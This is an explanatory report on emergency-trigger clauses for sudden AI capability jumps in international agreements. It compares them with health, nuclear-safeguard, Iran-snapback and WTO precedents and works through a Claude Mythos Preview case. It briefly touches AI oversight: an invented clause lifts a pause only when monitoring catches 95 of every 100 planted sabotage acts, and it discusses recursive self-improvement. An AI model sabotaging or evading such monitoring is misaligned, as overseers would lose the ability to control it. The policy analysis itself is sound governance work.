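# Emergency Triggers for Sudden AI Capability Jumps in International Agreements

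## What an emergency trigger is and what counts as a capability jump

An emergency trigger is a clause in an agreement that obliges the parties to act once a stated condition is met. Agreements on disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and trade contain such clauses. In an agreement on artificial intelligence, the condition would concern what AI systems can do, particularly frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time. Governments would agree in advance how to respond to a capability jump, which is a rise in capability that goes faster or further than the earlier trend led them to expect. The argument for agreeing early is that treaty negotiations usually take years, and a jump might leave only weeks to respond.

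No AI agreement between states in force in early December 2026 contained an emergency trigger. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is open to countries worldwide but is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, of which only the European Union had ratified. The White House Accord of September 2026 is an agreement between the US government and six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, with no listed commitment that depends on what a model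 can do. The United States and China also agreed that month to open a communication channel for AI incidents, though The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked whether the text defines an incident.

### The six elements of a trigger

AI companies' own safety policies contain the simplest version of the idea. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer delays release or further development until certain protections are in place. His example of a tripwire capability, a specific dangerous ability that calls for protections agreed in advance, is guiding a malicious user through producing a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in ways that reliably keep such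 advice from users, and must guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. A developer that cannot do both should not even store the model.

A company can write a rule like this for itself and then judge for itself whether the rule applies. Rival states will not accept that from one another, so a treaty clause has to spell out more. Here is an invented one:

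*If a model scores 200 or more on the agreed capability index, in tests that two accredited laboratories have run separately, the Joint Commission shall vote within seven days on whether to confirm the result. Once the Commission confirms it, the developer shall stop using the model to build other models. The developer may resume when the Commission finds that the developer's monitoring catches 95 of every 100 acts of sabotage planted by testers.*

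| Element | Words in the clause | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | "the agreed capability index" | Which quantity or event matters |
| Threshold | "200 or more" | The value at which the clause applies |
| Evidence | "tests that two accredited laboratories have run separately" | What counts as proof of that value |
| Decision-maker | "the Joint Commission shall vote within seven days" | Who declares that the clause applies, and how fast |
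| Emergency measure | "shall stop using the model to build other models" | What the parties must then do |
| Lifting condition | "monitoring catches 95 of every 100 acts of sabotage" | What ends the measure |

An indicator is easily confused with the evidence for it. If a developer reports that its own model scored 200, the indicator is the same as if two outside laboratories had reported that score, but a rival government would treat the two reports very differently. Letting the parties vote on whether the trigger has been met allows for judgment when the test results look odd, but it also lets a party block a finding that would hurt its own industry. An automatic clause prevents such blocking, but leaves nobody to catch a faulty test.

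Drafters can also leave the emergency measure vague. Karnofsky compared company policies in 2024 and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had tied specific protections to specific capability levels, while Google DeepMind had named its levels but planned to choose protections case by case. A treaty that followed Google DeepMind's approach would require its parties to respond but would not specify how.

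The lifting condition gets the least attention, although a "temporary" measure without one tends to become permanent or be ignored. A recent industry proposal does include one. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, welcomed the aim on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but questioned Pachocki's central indicator.

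### The basic measures of capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they run, which explains much of its appeal to treaty drafters. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported in the Chinese technology site IT之家's account of his article, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far fewer. A trigger set at 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the company's releases that year.

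A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark covers a narrow field, and it stops distinguishing between good models once they all solve nearly everything in it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical technique that places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model can receive a score even if nobody has run it on every test. In a common form of the theory, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model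 has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model with a time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The evaluation organisation METR publishes time horizon estimates, and analysts usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line.

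Developers also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training; lower is better. Loss doesn't capture the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and that effect can be large. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and found that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi made a similar point using OpenAI's own curve, which shows that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Developers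 could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could avoid the letter Z entirely and would then predict ordinary text badly.

Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems building more capable AI systems. It matters for triggers because each improvement could speed up the next, leaving less time to respond. No single score captures this process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes tracking three things: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute.

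### Three meanings of a jump

People use "jump" for at least three different events: a model crosses a fixed level, capability starts to rise faster, or a model departs from a forecast recorded beforehand. Suppose a treaty contains a test for each, all using the same invented index. The fixed level is 200. The rate test requires a rise of more than 18 points in twelve months, compared with an earlier pace of 12 points a year. The forecast test requires a score more than 5 points above a prediction that the parties' experts recorded six months earlier.

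| Model | Score | Rise over twelve months | Forecast | Which test it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 201 | 11 | 200 | Fixed level only |
| B | 195 | 20 | 193 | Faster rate only |
| C | 195 | 11 | 188 | Departure from forecast only |

Model A reaches 200 on schedule, so it is not sudden. Model B reflects faster progress, but the experts noticed the change in time to adjust their prediction. Model C continues the old pace in a year when the experts expected a chip shortage to slow progress. A government worried about a particular danger, such as help with weapons, would care most about A. A government worried about losing time to prepare would care about B, and perhaps about C, which shows that the experts misjudged the field.

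The tests also need different things from the capability measure. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has units of equal size, so ten points at the top may represent much more or much less improvement than ten points at the bottom. This is mostly not a problem for a fixed level, which only requires the index to rank models in the right order. Comparing this year's rise with last year's requires equal units, and so does any forecast test with a margin in points.

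It also takes a long time to establish that the rate of progress has changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, using data that include a model from November 2025, more than a year and a half later. The same analysis cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024. The two indicators therefore differ by six months on when the pace changed and by about a factor of two on how much.

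Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record for each of four capability measures, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later models' performance. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models showed a one-off step upward, then a slope two to three times as steep. The difference matters for a treaty because a single step might justify a short pause while evaluators catch up, but with a steeper slope they would keep falling behind.

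However, several other curves predicted later models nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not pin down a precise growth rate. This is a particular problem for forecast tests, because a score far above a straight line may sit on an exponential curve drawn through the same points. The parties would have to agree on a curve before they could judge whether a score was unexpected. This problem arose in practice with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026 that scored above the company's earlier trend.

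### False alarms and missed jumps

A trigger can go off when no dangerous jump has occurred (a false alarm) or fail to go off when one has (a missed jump). Karnofsky's primer gives a typical cause of each. A false alarm can happen when a model has memorised similar tasks from its training data and so seems to have an ability it lacks. A jump can be missed when testers prompt a model poorly or give it too few tools, so that it seems to lack an ability it has.

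Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose danger begins at a true ability of 200 on the invented index, and test scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points. With the threshold at 200, a dangerous model whose true ability is 201 goes undetected about 37% of the time, and a harmless one at 198 sets off the trigger about 25% of the time. If the parties lower the threshold to 196, the dangerous model goes undetected only 5% of the time, but the harmless one sets off the trigger in 75% of tests. Scatter of this size is realistic. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on the ECI, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4.

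Better measurement can reduce both errors. In the example, halving the scatter while keeping the threshold at 200 lowers the two rates to about 25% and 9%. Adding a second indicator reduces one error but increases the other. If either indicator can set off the trigger, the parties miss fewer jumps but have more false alarms. Requiring both indicators to agree has the opposite effect.

Karnofsky deliberately accepts more false alarms. The decisive experiment for his weapons example would have novices try to build and release a real weapon with a model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use easier substitutes, such as questions on biology. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is far from the tripwire, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it. He therefore describes a buffer, in which protections begin when tests suggest that the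 dangerous ability is near. A needless alarm causes a company some delay and expense. The harm is probably greater between states, because a government that has halted its leading developer for nothing will be harder to persuade the next time.

### Why a jump can stay inside a company for months

A developer knows a great deal about a model before anyone else can test it. Its staff see results during training, run private evaluations when training ends, and often use the model in their own research well before customers get it. Some reasons for delaying release are good, such as finishing safeguards against misuse. Competition also gives developers a reason to keep results private. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, he acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. The curve also showed a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next model,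 which OpenAI had not yet released.

The delay can last months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. The article is sceptical of Anthropic's motives. It points out that when the company later promised to delay a training run, nobody outside had seen the original plan, and the company's own documents were the only source for it. The same problem applies to any date a company gives for such a delay.

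Even a public risk report may rest on evidence the public cannot examine. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the Anthropic report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR could comment because Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions and shown it a draft of an internal review. A trigger based on the scores of released models could not detect a jump before release. If the danger is recursive self-improvement, the model may already be helping to build its successor in the months before then.

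## Emergency triggers in health, nuclear and trade agreements

Other treaties cover events that one party sees first and may want to hide. A country with a new disease outbreak knows about it before its neighbours and can lose trade and tourism by reporting it. A state that diverts plutonium from a power programme will conceal it for as long as it can. Governments have agreed on emergency clauses for both cases, and for sudden surges in imports. Four such clauses have a long enough record to learn from: the International Health Regulations, the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and the safeguard rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

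| Element | Health regulations | IAEA safeguards | Iran snapback | WTO safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Disease events | Nuclear material missing from peaceful use | A party's conduct under the deal | Imports of a product |
| Threshold | Risk to other states and a possible need for a joint response | One "significant quantity", such as 8 kg of plutonium | "Significant non-performance" | An unforeseen increase that causes or threatens serious injury to an industry |
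| Evidence | National data, laboratory results, outside reports | Accounts, seals, samples, inspections | The complaining state's belief | A published national investigation |
| Decision-maker | WHO's Director-General | IAEA Board of Governors | Any state in the deal, unless the Security Council votes to stop it | The importing government, subject to WTO tribunals |
| Emergency measure | Non-binding recommendations | Referral to the Security Council | Return of earlier UN sanctions | Temporary tariffs or quotas |
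| Lifting condition | The event no longer fits the definition | The state resolves the agency's questions | A new Security Council decision | A time limit of four years, or eight with an extension |

Not all of these are emergency triggers in the strict sense. The health regulations require a state to report an outbreak but only recommend how to respond, and the WTO rules allow import restrictions without requiring them.

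### Disease outbreaks: a low bar for reporting, a high bar for declaring

The health regulations contain two triggers. The first obliges a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO), and negotiators set it deliberately low. According to the text in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza is always notifiable. For any other event, officials work through four questions in Annex 2:

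1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

Two yes answers make the event notifiable, and a yes is easy to reach. Enquiries from foreign officials or the international media are enough for a yes to the fourth question. An unknown cause counts towards a yes to the second, so a government cannot wait until it has identified the pathogen. National authorities must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. In principle, WHO therefore hears of a serious event within three days of national authorities receiving the report.

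The regulations also cover governments that do not report an event. WHO may consider reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows. Other states must also report, as far as practicable within 24 hours, any evidence of a risk abroad that reaches them through infected travellers or contaminated goods.

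The second trigger is the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern", defined as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and potentially calls for a coordinated response. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one after consulting the affected government and then an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which only advises. The government may put its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement.

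This second trigger worked slowly in January 2020. The committee met on 22 January to discuss the new coronavirus in China and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. When it met again the next day, China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, the virus was passing between people, and travellers had carried it to several other countries (WHO, 2020). Several members still thought a declaration premature because of its "restrictive and binary nature". A week later, WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) reported 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths in China, plus 83 cases in 18 other countries. The committee now agreed, and the Director-General declared an emergency the same day.

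Confirmed cases in China had risen almost fourteenfold in those seven days, though some of the rise must reflect wider testing. The definition of an emergency had not changed, and the evidence on 23 January arguably met it already. The experts hesitated because they could only declare an emergency or not, and declaring one looked drastic. Yet the declaration imposed very little. The committee advised against travel or trade restrictions, and governments that restricted travel anyway only had to send WHO their reasons within 48 hours.

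In both meetings the committee urged WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, below a full emergency. The 2024 amendments instead added a level above a full emergency. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions: wide spread, overwhelmed health systems, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for rapid and enhanced international action. A high risk of the first three is enough, so the Director-General can declare one before they occur. Think Global Health explains the new level as a way to raise a stronger alarm, after a slow response to COVID-19 under rules that did not define a pandemic. But it would not have helped the committee on 23 January, because members were unsure whether the outbreak was even an ordinary international emergency. A pandemic emergency also adds almost no duties under the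 regulations beyond those of an ordinary one.

For AI, the reporting trigger is the better model. It uses several rough questions and a short deadline, and governments don't have to prove danger before notifying others. An AI version might require a government to notify the other parties within a day if two of the following were true of a model in its territory: it beat the recorded forecast by a wide margin, its developer could not explain why, it was already doing research inside the company, or rivals could probably reproduce it within months. Negotiators could test such a list before adopting it. In 2009, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested the reliability of the Annex 2 process by asking the national offices of 193 countries to apply it to ten fictitious events.

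The health system also had advantages that AI lacks. Doctors can test for a known pathogen, so reporting deadlines can depend on a confirmed case. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* starts the 24-hour clock for a listed disease when a case is confirmed, while officials may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO first. In January 2020 China shared the genetic sequence of the virus, which allowed other countries to diagnose it themselves. If a company shared its test results, a foreign government would still need the model to run its own tests. Infected people also travel by plane, and the country where they land can report the outbreak. Other countries could not detect a model in this way if a company used it only on its own premises, although the company's staff might partly fill this gap if the agreement let the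 monitoring body act on their reports.

### Nuclear material: a threshold with a clock

IAEA inspectors check that a state's declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their threshold is the significant quantity, which the IAEA safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This amount allows for losses during manufacture. The agency pairs it with a conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

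| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | Same amounts | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The less work a state has left to turn its material into a bomb, the smaller the amount that counts and the shorter the estimated time. The estimates are cautious because they assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the process and finished the other parts of the bomb.

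The agency uses conversion times to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion, a standard it calls timely detection. It has traditionally aimed to detect diversion within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low enriched uranium. The one-month goal is a compromise, since a state that diverted metal the day after an inspection could in theory finish the weapon parts before the next inspection.

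This method is probably the most useful one AI negotiators could take from nuclear safeguards. They would start with the harm and work backwards to the inspection schedule. For a trigger to be timely, the interval between checks plus the time needed to analyse the results and reach a decision must be no more than the time from the first detectable sign to serious danger. Suppose the danger is a model that builds a much stronger successor, and that this would take at least ten weeks. If evaluators need three weeks for their tests and governments need one week to vote, checks must take place at least every six weeks. If AI research speeds up and the ten weeks shrink to five, checks must be weekly. An annual review would be too infrequent in either case.

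The glossary also distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to one. Interim inspections can reveal abrupt diversion, and a periodic balance of everything that entered, left and remained at a site can reveal protracted diversion. If an AI trigger compared each model only with the previous one, a developer could release, or use internally, ten slightly better models in a row without setting it off. Also comparing each model with a fixed earlier one would detect the accumulated improvement.

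Iran shows how much the system depends on access. Before Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. That is roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. If it is still a pure compound, the glossary's conversion time is one to three weeks. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety in the same month as the strikes. In late October 2026, sixteen months later and against a goal of one month, Iran had still not given the agency the information and access it needed to verify the material, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

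The response was also weak. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, its first such referral of Iran in twenty years. NDTV described the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. A well-designed threshold therefore helped little once inspectors had lost access and the Council was divided.

Access would be easier for AI inspectors in one respect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The IAEA's staff, by contrast, spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and checked more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Deciding what to count would be harder. If eight kilograms of plutonium leave one building, they must turn up in another or be missing from the accounts, but someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The IAEA can also use the same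 kilogram figure for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. Compute is the closest thing AI has to a countable material, but a treaty would have to keep revising its compute figures as developers came to need less.

### The Iran snapback: letting inaction trigger the response

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but a new sanctions resolution would need the consent of Russia and China, which hold vetoes in the Security Council. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) notes that the drafters deliberately structured the mechanism to prevent a veto.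 They did so by changing what the Council votes on. The steps appear in paragraphs 11 and 12 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
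3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Normally this protects a state with a powerful ally. Here, however, the vote is on continuing sanctions relief, so the United States, the United Kingdom or France can end the relief with a single veto, while Russia and China cannot use their vetoes to preserve it. If the Council deadlocks or does not act, the sanctions return. UN News (2025) also describes their return as automatic if the draft resolution fails.

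Under the clause, the complaining state can tell the Council during the 30 days that the issue has been resolved, and the sanctions relief then continues. But once the sanctions are back, lifting them requires a new Council decision, which any permanent member can veto.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, sent their notification on 28 August 2025. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and Iran had stopped implementing its nuclear commitments in February 2021. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) reports IAEA findings that Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and that its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted 202.8 kilograms. These breaches were years old by August 2025, but the matter had become urgent because Resolution 2231, and with it the option to restore sanctions, was due to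 expire on 18 October 2025.

In the vote on 19 September, four members supported continued relief, nine opposed it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension to allow more time for talks failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The 30 days ran out on 27 September, and the snapback had worked as a legal mechanism in the way its drafters intended.

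Russia, China and Iran denied that the snapback had happened. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative told the Council. They made two main arguments. The first was that the E3 had no standing to complain because they had broken the deal themselves, by not delivering the promised economic benefits after the American withdrawal. The second, which Russia set out in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, was that the snapback has to start with a referral to the deal's own dispute process. The E3 replied that they had activated that process in January 2020. Iran and Russia answered that not all the parties had recognised this.

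The wording of the resolution favours the E3. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" the parties to use the dispute process, and paragraph 11 requires only a notification from a state that believes a breach has occurred. It does not require that state to have kept its own commitments. Standing had already been disputed in 2020, when the United States claimed that it could still start a snapback two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant, and the United Nations (2020) circulated its legal argument. Most Council members rejected the claim, and the sanctions were not reimposed. An AI agreement should therefore state whether a party that has left, or is itself in breach, may still set off the trigger.

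The dispute has since severely hampered enforcement of the restored measures, which a sanctions committee and its panel of experts are supposed to oversee. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out the two irreconcilable positions on whether these bodies exist again. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that the Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees for 2026. In September the Iran committee had no chair and no experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Later that month, Russia and China vetoed an American attempt to extend expert monitoring of the sanctions, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). On 2 December Iran repeated in a letter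 that Resolution 2231 had expired permanently in October 2025, as quoted in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

So Russia and China could still block the appointment of the people meant to monitor the sanctions, even though they could not veto the sanctions' return, because the drafters had reversed the default only for the legal rule and not for the institutions. An AI agreement that borrowed the reversed vote could avoid this by applying it to the monitoring body as well, so that its staff and budget continue unless the parties vote to end them.

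The reversed vote also suits AI because whoever wants to carry on as before must build a majority. After a report of a capability jump, an agreed pause would begin on a set date unless the parties voted that the model was safe to continue. False alarms would do more harm under this rule, since a single suspicious or hostile government could start the countdown to a pause. Requiring two or three governments to file the notification together would reduce that risk.

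The snapback was workable because of two features that an AI agreement would not have from the start. First, the sanctions were already set out in six earlier resolutions, so nobody had to negotiate the response during a crisis. Drafters of an AI agreement would need to write the measures beforehand. Second, other countries carry out the sanctions and don't need Iran's cooperation. A training pause depends on the company and government that the other parties distrust. An automatic measure that outsiders control, such as a halt to chip exports, would be closer to the snapback. But it could also lead the targeted country to abandon its own commitments. Resolution 2231 recorded in advance Iran's warning that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments.

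### WTO safeguards: what counts as unforeseen

Trade negotiators lower tariffs based on how they expect imports to change, and sometimes they are badly wrong. Article XIX of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade therefore lets a government suspend a tariff cut if, "as a result of unforeseen developments" and of its trade commitments, imports rise enough to cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers. This is the closest an established treaty comes to a forecast test.

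The leading early case concerned the United States' tariff on women's fur felt hats. The United States cut the tariff in 1947 and withdrew the cut in 1950, after a change in fashion brought a surge of imports. Czechoslovakia complained. The working party that examined the case in 1951 took "unforeseen" to cover developments after the tariff negotiation that the negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee. Its members accepted that everyone knows hat fashions change, but found that the American negotiators could not have been expected to foresee how far this change would go and how strongly it would affect competition.

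That reasoning fits AI well. Everybody expects models to improve, but the size of an improvement can be unforeseen. It is hard to prove afterwards what a reasonable negotiator should have expected. The parties to an AI agreement would avoid most of that argument if they had a forecast recorded in advance.

The WTO's 1994 Agreement on Safeguards set detailed conditions for import restrictions but left out the phrase "unforeseen developments", so the test at first seemed to have been dropped. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, ruled in cases about Argentina's restrictions on footwear and South Korea's on dairy products that Article XIX still applied and that a government must demonstrate unforeseen developments as a matter of fact. In 2001, in a case about American restrictions on lamb, it added that the demonstration must come before the measure takes effect, in the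 report of the national authority that investigated the imports.

The footwear case also defined a surge as an increase in imports that is "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough" to cause or threaten serious injury. Argentina had found a rise by comparing imports in the first and last years of its investigation, but imports had peaked in between and then fallen for two years. The Appellate Body held that an authority must look at the whole trend. The same caution applies to inferring a jump in AI capability from two benchmark scores a year apart.

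The dispute over US steel tariffs shows how demanding and slow the test became. The United States imposed tariffs of up to 30% in March 2002, citing the Asian and Russian financial crises and the strong dollar as unforeseen developments. These had plainly occurred, but the Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003, partly because the investigators had not explained how those developments had led to higher imports of each of the steel products concerned. The United States lifted the tariffs the following month, after about twenty months, and exporters received no compensation for that period. If an AI agreement also allowed action before review, a developer could spend most of two years under a pause that turned out to have no legal basis. Requiring full proof first would be worse for an emergency that develops in weeks.

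The provisional measures in the Agreement on Safeguards offer a partial answer. In critical circumstances, where delay would do damage that is hard to repair, a government can raise tariffs on a preliminary finding based on clear evidence. The increase can last no more than 200 days, and the government must refund the money if the full investigation does not support the measure. The same two stages could work for AI, with a short pause on early evidence and a longer one only if a proper evaluation confirmed the jump. Two hundred days would be far too long for the first stage because frontier models follow one another so quickly. A delayed training run also can't be refunded as simply as a tariff, but the parties could set up a fund to compensate developers for false alarms.

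Full measures are subject to more limits than any of the other three clauses imposes. They may last four years, or eight if a new investigation shows that they are still necessary and the industry is adjusting. The government has to relax them at regular intervals, and it normally cannot restrict the same product again until it has waited as long as the original measure lasted. It must also try to agree on compensation with the exporting countries, which may otherwise raise their own tariffs in return, though in many cases only after three years. These conditions discourage governments from declaring emergencies for convenience. For AI, a fixed end date on its own would be a mistake, because a dangerous model does not become safe after four years. If the pause instead lapsed on a set date unless the parties renewed it on fresh evidence, they would still be under pressure to review it, but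 the agreement would not assume that the danger had passed.

Trade safeguards work as well as they do because customs officers count imports at the border, and national authorities can collect sales, production and employment figures from the firms that say imports have harmed them. There is no similar border count for AI capabilities. The trade system also relied on judges whom both sides accepted. This part of the system weakened when the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019. Since then, a government that loses before a WTO panel has been able to keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which now has no members.

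## Claude Mythos Preview: would a trigger based on trends have fired?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On the company's internal version of the ECI, the new model scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models. No agreement required anyone to respond, but the published figures are enough to work out what a trend-based clause would have done. With a sensible threshold, the clause would have fired in April on Anthropic's own scores, while on the public scores it would not have fired that spring.

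### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic measured the departure in the system card, or technical report, for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its models, ending with Opus 4.6, and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, roughly five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored only 1.0 point above the line, within the trend's margin of error.

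The jump may not have passed, though, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview and is probably a smaller model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos system card, cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If a treaty had lifted its emergency measure as soon as a developer's next model returned to trend, the measure would have ended after nine days, while Anthropic still had the model that caused the alarm. The condition for lifting the measure should therefore apply to the developer's best model, even if its latest model is weaker.

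A test of the rate of progress would have had another problem, because its result depends on where the analyst ends the old trend. Anthropic tried two break points. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. A treaty trigger set at a doubling of the pace would have fired only with the break at Opus 4.6.

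Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this, but acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspected that the jump came from larger or better pretraining, and guessed that Anthropic had used about 10^27 FLOP. If he was right, the jump may have been a one-off, whereas one caused by AI doing the research could recur. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. Outsiders could not have identified the cause in April, so a clause that required them to would have been useless.

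### Building the trigger step by step

The public index makes a better worked example than Anthropic's scores, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had to read off a chart. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that held the record when they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A line through all 13 rises 14 points a year. A working trigger would have to forecast each new record from the previous ones, because the models that came later would not exist yet.

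The forecast is a + bt, where t is the release date, b is the slope of a line fitted to the earlier records and a is the line's starting level. If the new model scores s, its departure from the trend is

d = s − (a + bt).

For example, the 11 records before 23 April 2026 give a slope of 13.4 points a year and a forecast of 159.4 for that day. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released that day, scored 161.7, so d = +2.3.

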